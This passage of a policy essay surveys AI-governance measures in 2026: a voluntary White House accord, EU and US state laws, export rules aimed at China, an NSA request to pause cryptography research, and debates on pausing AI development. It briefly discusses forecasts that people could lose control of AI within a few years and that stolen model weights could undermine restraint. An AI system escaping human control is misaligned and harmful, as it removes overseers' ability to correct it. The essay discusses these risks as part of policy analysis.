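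The signers didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They also set no penalties. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to. The accord may therefore have changed little.

The commitments had no dates until December. After meeting the government's AI task force on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board meetings by the January date, according to CNA (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of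 February, based on the 120 days given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Promises to let in outside evaluators did spread quickly. Anthropic made one, OpenAI matched it within a day, and the accord recommended something similar 17 days later. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which companies copy a rival's good practices to avoid losing recruits and customers to it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

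Competition can evidently favour safety when employees care about it and can change employers. But Zvi reports that the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect. This is a reason to expect competitors to copy announcements sooner than practices that conflict with their other interests.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

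Binding laws moved more slowly. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. These powers cover every provider that sells in Europe, including Chinese ones, so they handle leakage better than most other measures.

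The fine may still be too low to make competition favour careful firms. In the earlier growth example, that happened only once the expected penalty passed about 7.7% of a firm's growth factor. A loss of 3% would fall short of that even if the Commission caught every offender every year. The example uses invented numbers, but it suggests that the power to keep a model out of the European market matters more than the fine.

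California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. The New York law applies to developers with revenues above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue, so the law will have to work mainly through publicity.

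Publicity works only if companies report honestly. Zvi says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one that it treats as its real policy. He worries that a less careful company could write a risk report that meets every requirement and reveals little.

Illinois has gone furthest on this problem. A law its governor signed in July 2026 will require large developers to have independent audits every year, but only from 2028. If chip sales keep growing at their recent rate, the computing power sold each quarter will be about four times as large when the audits start. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politics to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and AI to the faster-moving hobbits.

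In 2025 opponents of state AI rules tried to get Congress to ban them without replacing them with federal ones. The attempt failed, and some of the state laws exist only because it did.

### Limits aimed at China

The measures most likely to change how soon frontier AI is developed restrict only China. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a loophole in the export controls, as the nuclear supplier countries did with theirs after India's first nuclear test.

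The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. That delay would be much longer than any caused by the American pauses. But this is a forecast by a company that wants the rule withdrawn. The rule was also less than three weeks old in early December, so Moonshot had not had time to find a way around it.

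Slowing a rival can also make it harder to reach an agreement with that rival. In mid-November the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. A Chinese spokesperson, asked about the promise days before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, objected to “closed, exclusive groupings” (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). American officials hope the limits will give them a larger lead and so more room to be careful, but the limits also give Chinese officials more reason to think that any proposal to slow down is meant to keep them behind.

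Chip limits also don't prevent theft. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he says in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, China could steal a superintelligent system halfway through its development, and the American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if their models were going wrong. If he is right, strong security would make later restraint easier, and each company can improve its own security without anyone else's agreement.

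### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The government assessed that the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat.

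According to Zvi's *AI #197*, eight companies and the government also urged everyone to switch quickly to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. This is differential development, because it tries to get the defence into use before the attack spreads. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The United States made that assumption about encryption software in the 1990s and was wrong. Far fewer organisations can build AI systems that make these discoveries than could write encryption software then, but the better open models are only some months behind.

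### Whom the measures bound

The table sorts the measures by what they have changed so far. None of them was meant to keep frontier AI from existing.

| Measure | Date or duration | What it changed | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Use, for 19 days | One company |
| OpenAI's pauses | Just over two weeks in summer, then 20 September to 1 October | Timing, and some training methods | One company, by choice |
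| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Form, and timing by a month or so | One company, by choice |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September, first deadlines 31 December | Little yet | Six American companies, by promise |
| EU enforcement powers | Since 2 August | Little visible yet | Every provider that sells in Europe |
| California law | Since January 2026 | What developers disclose | Large developers |
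| New York and Illinois laws | From January 2027 | Nothing yet | Large developers |
| Rule on remote computing | Since 19 November | Possibly timing, in China | One side of the rivalry |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Early December | Use, and perhaps order | Two companies, which restricted access |

Each measure that has clearly changed something bound one or two companies for a few weeks. The rules that cover most competitors have barely taken effect, and no measure yet binds the leading companies in both America and China. Because of leakage, such partial limits should leave the overall pace of AI development about the same.

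The figures for computing power are consistent with that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown by about 6.5% during OpenAI's two pauses, which lasted about 25 days in all. More chips also let a company make up some of the lost time. If a laboratory's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a 100-day training run that starts 25 days late finishes only about 20 days late.

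In 2023, growth had been roughly sixfold a year. The fall to 2.5-fold is a far bigger change than all the pauses together made, and none of the measures in the table was designed to cause it. But chip sales are a poor guide to how fast AI improves. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips do this work better. Neither figure includes better algorithms, which AI increasingly helps to write.

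### Two years without a control group

Events have shown that a government can take a leading model off the market and that a company in a close race can stop its own training. However, one case doesn't show how much a longer pause would achieve. OpenAI stopped for 11 days and still released a leading model in November, but it might have lost far more customers if it had stopped for a year.

Rivals don't make a good control group, because each one's choices affect the others. When OpenAI pauses, Anthropic may gain customers or may relax because its competitor has slowed down. Either way, Anthropic behaves differently than it would have without the pause. The break-in, the employees' statement, several public resignations, Amodei's essay and the accord also all happened between July and October. If the companies are more careful in 2027, it will be hard to know which of these caused the change.

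The remote-computing rule offers the best chance of a proper comparison. Some Chinese laboratories probably rely heavily on chips rented abroad, while others have more of their own. If the releases of those that rent heavily fall behind the others' after 19 November, having kept pace before, the rule is a likely cause. Economists used the same method to compare firms inside and outside Europe's carbon market, though they had thousands of firms and China has only a handful of leading AI laboratories.

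### Proposals to slow everyone

A treaty would bind all the serious rivals. Its advocates have drafted one that would ban superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, and they accept that it would impose costs on the industry and financial markets.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the research company Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that there won't be such a treaty between the United States and China on the present course. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they say that the US Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China had stopped. They expect the two presidents to make a deal only after an AI disaster that kills many people, and they want the United States to prepare the enforcement tools now. This is sensible even if a disaster is unlikely,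 because inspectors would need the same tools for an agreement reached calmly.

The most modest form of cooperation has been slow. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The channel still wasn't working in mid-November, and VOA reported that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Any limit on the speed of AI progress also requires a way to measure it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text before later training turns them into assistants and agents. A regulator could track that score, but it wouldn't reflect abilities that come from the later training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

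Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks one company could pause without waiting for a treaty. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move those employees to safety work and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. The option to resume limits what the company can lose if rivals keep going. Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against pausing alone.

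The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives Irving some support, since their players mostly responded to what the opponent had just done. But the players saw every move and could tell at once whether the other had slowed down, while an AI company would have to guess from job advertisements, rumours and release dates. Irving points out that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence, so a promise to stop if others stop isn't necessarily easier to get than a plain pause.

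### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo agree

Ege Erdil, who wrote the Mechanize essay on inevitability with two co-authors, is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. On 27 November he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and thinks that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless they slow the companies down substantially. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had expected them to disagree more (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

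Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself very quickly by writing better software, without waiting for more chips. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They also disagree about how well very capable AI systems would treat people, and how much we can infer about that from today's being mostly pleasant.

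Erdil therefore thinks it is too early to pause. If the public doesn't yet understand the danger, an early pause could waste political support that will be needed more later. Kokotajlo could answer that if research is automated next year, there may be no later chance to pause. Each position is reasonable given its holder's own estimates, so more evidence about the speed of automation could bring them closer together.

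Yet they agree that even a 20% chance is enough to require a serious plan, and that nobody has one. They also agree that if making superintelligence go well will take a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. Erdil can accept this without contradicting the essay, because a treaty might change how and when superintelligence arrives without preventing it. But if a treaty can affect whether superintelligence goes well, the essay was wrong that people can only choose whether to hasten automation.

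For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam.
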